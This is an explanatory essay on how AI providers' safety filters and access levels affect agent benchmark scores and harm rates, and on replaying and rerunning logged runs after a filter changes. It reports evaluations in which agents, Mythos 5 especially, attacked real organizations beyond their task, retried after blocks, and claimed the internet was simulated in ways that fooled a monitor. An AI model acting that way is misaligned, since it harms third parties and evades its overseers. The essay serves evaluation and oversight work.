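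If the user is a criminal, the 50 blocks in the first row are correct and the residual harm rate is zero, but if the user is a penetration tester with a signed contract, the same blocks are false positives and the completion rate is zero. Anthropic addresses this by verifying the customer in advance.

The Defense Access row is harder to classify. That level doesn't cover simulated attacks, so by Anthropic's rules the 46 blocks were probably correct and the four completed trials were misses. If about 34 trials would have succeeded without blocks, the filter stopped around 30 and let through about 12%. A repeat of the test could easily produce two or eight successes.

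The counts also imply that all four trials that avoided a block succeeded, compared with 68% of trials under Red Team Access. If the true success rate were 68%, four out of four would succeed by chance about one time in five. Alternatively, a quick, successful attack may go through fewer checks, which would give the filter fewer chances to stop it.

Anthropic warns that while it refines the safeguards, they may still block approved customers' permitted work. The last row, with zero blocks in 50 trials, is consistent with this warning because the true block rate could still be as high as about 6%.

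An agent can also lose its level of access for administrative reasons. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users, including administrators. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes someone. Adding a 76th user could therefore reduce a penetration-testing agent's completion rate from two-thirds to zero.

### Fable 5 against Mythos 5

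CyScenarioBench contains only attacks. For ordinary work, the best comparison is still between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. In their system card, Anthropic gives scores for both models on the same tasks in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench tests repairs to real software projects, and OSWorld tests work on a computer desktop. Fable 5's scores include answers from its fallback model, Opus 4.8.

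| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The filters made almost no difference on the first three. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety block (93 of 445, from five attempts at each of 89 tasks), and Opus 4.8 finished those trials.

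In the other 79.1%, the same model did all the work in both configurations, so the average scores there should match. The 3.7-point gap must then come from the 20.9%, an average loss of about 18 points per affected trial. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points overall, and if each fallback had lowered the score by that much, Fable 5 would have scored 86.9%. Opus 4.8 may be unusually weak on the blocked tasks, or taking over partway through may hurt its performance. Chance could also explain much of a gap this size.

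Without fallback, the score would have fallen much further, to about 70% if the blocked trials were of average difficulty and all of them failed. The same model could therefore score 88%, 84% or about 70% on this benchmark, depending on its filters and whether the developer used fallback.

For most benchmarks, the system card gives a score for only one of the two configurations. On the hard half of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, it gives 46.1% for Mythos 5 and 40% for Opus 4.8, but no score for Fable 5. Because Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology blocked, its users would probably have got a score close to Opus 4.8's 40%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the card gives 94.1% for Mythos 5. Vals AI, which counted blocks as failures, scored Fable 5 at 55.56% on the same benchmark.

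Anthropic left Fable 5 out of the cybersecurity results because its scores would have been close to Opus 4.8's. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known browser vulnerability into a working attack, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. Mythos 5 also made 410 unfiltered attempts (five at each of 41 vulnerabilities under each of two test conditions), so Anthropic probably ran the safeguards over recorded runs.

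The filter flagged 99% of runs, on average after 27 turns. An attacker using Fable 5 would have had the stronger model's help until the flag, and Opus 4.8's help afterward. We can't tell from the flag rate alone how much that early help is worth.

### OpenAI's most permissive level uses a different model

OpenAI also has three levels of access, but moving between them can change more than the filter. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Under Trusted Access, classifiers refuse vetted defenders less often on work such as malware analysis, but safeguards still block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber is for authorized red teaming and penetration testing, and OpenAI trained it to be more permissive.

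OpenAI illustrates the levels with a request for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, which a defender might use to check a fix. With standard safeguards, either a filter flags the chat or the model declines and offers safer help. With Trusted Access, the model writes the demonstration. If the user then asks to try it on a live address, the model with Trusted Access declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

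The refusal to try a live address appears to come from the model itself, so loosening a classifier wouldn't remove it. Switching from standard to Trusted Access may also change more than a classifier, such as the instructions the model receives, because the model itself sometimes declines the first request under standard access.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was trained to refuse less than GPT-5.5, so if a company switches its agent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber and the agent finishes more jobs, the company can't attribute the gain to a change in filters. It also can't assume that GPT-5.5's safety record carries over, because a model trained to refuse less may attempt more harmful actions. OpenAI says it didn't intend the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so differences in completed work probably come mainly from fewer refusals.

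### What happened when testers switched the filters off

Developers and government testers often turn filters off to measure the model. In one such evaluation, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with live internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two.

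The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Willison was not at all surprised by the attacks, because the institute had deliberately disabled the classifiers and given the agents internet access. The ten runs are 8% of the total, but because of these test conditions, that isn't an estimate of how often a deployed agent attacks strangers.

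UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, this time in a full simulation and again without the cyber classifiers. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people install, on targets outside the task's scope.

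Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation that reversed the ranking. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior across 54,218 tasks, while Sol received 73. Astra looks about half as dangerous as Sol in this test, but almost five times as dangerous in the other. Even without a filter, a model's harm rate depends on the work it is given and the temptations in that work.

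Anthropic found similar behavior in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers that Anthropic adds to released products.

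That is one run in about 23,500, compared with one in 12 for UK AISI, although both involved Mythos 5. The difference is so large mainly because most of Anthropic's runs presumably never presented the same opportunity.

In July, Anthropic saw these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' values, because the models had described the internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had spent much of its run trying to publish a malicious software package, and evidence that the internet was real hardly changed its behavior. It generally stopped only when a message stated outright that the target was real.

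Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, so Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. The drop from Mythos 5 to the newer models is more informative than any single rate.

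### The case for keeping an unfiltered record

If Anthropic had run the original evaluations with Fable 5's cyber classifiers on, it would have recorded no attacks and would not have learned that the model attacks real companies under some conditions. When it later fed the saved runs to the classifiers for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, all three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions.

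An unfiltered record shows how often the model attempts harm in the tested situations. A record made behind a filter can hide those attempts, particularly if it contains only final outcomes. An unfiltered record also stays useful after a filter change, because replacing a classifier doesn't retrain the model. Mythos 5's tendencies were the same before and after Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in July. Attacks saved from unfiltered runs can be used to test later filters.

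### The case against relying on it

An unfiltered record gives the wrong completion rate for almost everyone who uses the product. The error is largest on CyScenarioBench, but even on the more ordinary tasks in Terminal-Bench, blocks could lower the completion rate by a few points to nearly 20, depending on the fallback setting.

An unfiltered record also gives the wrong harm rate, usually too high, because the filter would stop some of the harmful actions and testers choose situations in which harm is likely. Anthropic believes the behavior in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. An unfiltered rate from a hacking exercise is very weak evidence of how often an agent that repairs login services would cause harm, although a deployed agent could still meet a situation that no tester thought of.

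Even an unfiltered record can become less predictive when filters change, because filters can affect what the model attempts. A blocked agent may try another route, making attempts that would never appear in an unfiltered run. A block that ends the run can also prevent later attempts. When another model takes over, the results depend on that model's tendencies too. Anthropic describes Fable 5's overall behavior as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, so predicting it takes unfiltered records for both of those models.

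A company deciding whether to let its agent keep working next week, with nothing changed, should rely mainly on the filtered record, because it comes from the product as customers use it, including false blocks, retries and fallbacks. An unfiltered record becomes more useful when the company wants to know what would happen if the filter failed or the provider replaced it.

Most customers can't switch off a provider's filters to make an unfiltered record. They can get part of the same information by logging every harmful action the filters stop. These logs won't include harmful actions the agent would have attempted if an earlier one hadn't been blocked, but they distinguish an agent that behaved well from one that the filters restrained.

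### What replay can establish

Replaying saved runs through a new filter can show which runs the filter would interrupt. But the result can depend heavily on what the filter receives, as Anthropic's replay of the three July incidents shows.

The cyber classifiers triggered so early because the instructions described an offensive exercise. That is weak evidence that they would catch the same behavior if it emerged during an innocent task, so Anthropic also scored the models' actions without the instructions. In every transcript, each classifier's probe flagged more than 40% of turns, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But Fable 5's safeguard has a second stage after the probe, so the complete filter might block fewer turns.

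Anthropic also replayed the incidents through auto mode's action filter. It then restarted the models from points where the filter would have denied an action, told them about the denial and let them continue. This technique is called resampling. The last column summarizes a limited number of these tests.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Usual behavior after a denial |
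|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Tried similar actions and got blocked again |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stopped attacking the real target but kept gathering information |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. The replay supports this for the cyber classifiers but only partly for auto mode. Anthropic suspects the 7% is so low because the internal model's run looked like a normal hacking exercise, and auto mode is instructed not to block the intended activities of such an exercise.

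### Why replay can't predict what follows a block

The 66% for Mythos 5 is the share of actions that auto mode denied when it was applied to a recording in which every action had already gone ahead. In a live run, the first denial would have changed what Mythos 5 did next. It might have made a dozen similar attempts, which would have raised the percentage, or found an approach that auto mode allowed, which would have lowered it.

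The models also reacted too differently to denials to support a general rule. Opus 4.7 generally stopped after a denial, but a developer who assumed the same of Mythos 5 would badly underestimate how many further attempts it makes. A replay can't show how an agent would react to a new filter's denial, because the recording contains no response to it.

Resampling provides a response, but another model often has to simulate the results of the agent's commands, and these may be unrealistic. The agent also starts with a history of harmful actions in its context, which may make it more likely to continue. When Anthropic tested newer models on the old transcripts, a different model had produced that history, and most of those tests covered only one turn.

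A developer who checks only the agent's next action after a denial message could be too optimistic, because the message's effect might fade over later turns. Anthropic found that a reminder's effect faded this way. At points where Mythos 5 was about to do harm, it inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. A live rerun avoids these problems by letting the agent continue in a working copy of the environment, where commands have real results but can't hurt real customers.

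### Updating an old record

Suppose the login-repair agent has 1,000 saved runs from the past three months, and the provider then replaces one of its filters. In this invented example, 800 of the runs involved routine faults, such as a full disk, and 200 involved authentication code. The old filter blocked none of them. The agent finished 768 of the routine jobs (96%) and 172 of the authentication jobs (86%), for an overall completion rate of 94%.

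The company first replays all 1,000 runs through the new filter and counts those with at least one block.

| Type of job | Runs | Runs the new filter would block | Finished runs with no block | Possible completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 16 | 753 | 94–96% |
| Authentication | 200 | 60 | 122 | 61–91% |

The lower end of each range assumes that every blocked run fails, and the upper end assumes that every blocked run succeeds. The ranges don't account for chance variation. The range for routine jobs is narrow enough that the company can keep using most of the old record, but the range for authentication jobs is too wide to be much use.

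The company therefore reruns 100 authentication jobs in a test copy of the service, with the new filter on. The agent finishes 74, which puts the true rate between about 65% and 82%. Combining the two types of job gives an overall completion rate of about 91%, only three points lower than before, but the rate for authentication jobs has dropped 12 points, from 86% to 74%.

Rerunning some routine jobs would also help. If the agent finishes far fewer of them than the replay predicts, something besides the filter has probably changed, such as the model or the harness. Rerunning everything with the old filter would be a better check, but the provider may no longer offer it.

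The company also wants to know whether the agent is still safe. If harm occurs in a share $h$ of runs, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-h)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% limit on the harm rate:

$$(1-h)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded to the nearest whole number. The harm rate could still be as high as 0.3% if the 1,000 old runs had no harm, and as high as 3% if the 100 reruns had none. Establishing an upper limit of 0.1% from new runs alone would take about 3,000 runs with no harm.

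The old runs may still put an upper limit on the harm rate. If the agent never attempted anything harmful in 1,000 logged runs, its attempt rate is probably below 0.3%. Harm can't occur without an attempt, so the harm rate would stay below 0.3% even if the new filter missed everything. This assumes that the agent doesn't respond to the new filter's blocks with harmful workarounds, which is another reason to do live reruns.

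Now suppose there was still no harm, but only because the old filter had stopped one harmful attempt in each of five runs. Five in 1,000 is compatible with an attempt rate of up to about 1.05%. The company replays the five attempts, and the new filter blocks them all, but that result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 45%. Multiplying the two limits gives a cautious ceiling of about 0.5% for the harm rate with the new filter.

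A larger set of attacks would narrow this. If the new filter caught all of 300 harmful attempts, its miss rate would probably be below 1%, and the ceiling would fall to about 0.01%. These estimates hold only if the 300 attempts resemble what the agent actually does. Attacks copied from a public benchmark might be much easier to recognize than an agent resetting a database without authorization while it fixes a login problem.

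The 3/*n* limit is also too low when runs resemble one another. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's July report attacked the same company, because all four came from the same evaluation. A thousand repairs of the same few faults provide much less evidence about how an agent would handle an unfamiliar fault than a thousand varied jobs would.

Finally, a search that finds no harm may have missed some. Anthropic's first search missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only after assembling more transcripts, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Automated review can also fail. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about half when those claims were removed.

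### What to log

A company can do these calculations only if it saved the right information before the filter changed. For each run, it should log:

- which model produced each step, including any fallback model
- the filter configuration, including the access level and what happens after a block
- the harness version, the agent's instructions and the tools it could use
- the type of task and what the user authorized
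- every filter check, with its score and result, including checks that allowed the content
- the full text of every blocked request or action, and a later judgment of whether the block was correct
- what happened next, such as a retry, a different approach, a switch to another model or a decision by a person
- whether the agent finished the task correctly, whether it caused harm, and how anyone checked

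The company should also save files, web pages and command results as the agent received them, because replay isn't possible without the filter's original inputs. These logs may contain passwords and customer data, so they need their own protection.

A provider may not disclose its filter's scores or version number. A customer can still detect many changes by sending the same harmless requests every day, taken from the agent's work and including some close to the blocking boundary. If the filter normally blocks five of 50 and one morning blocks 15, the provider has probably changed something. The customer can then start replaying saved runs through any filters it controls, and rerunning jobs through those it doesn't, before the agent's next repair on a live service.
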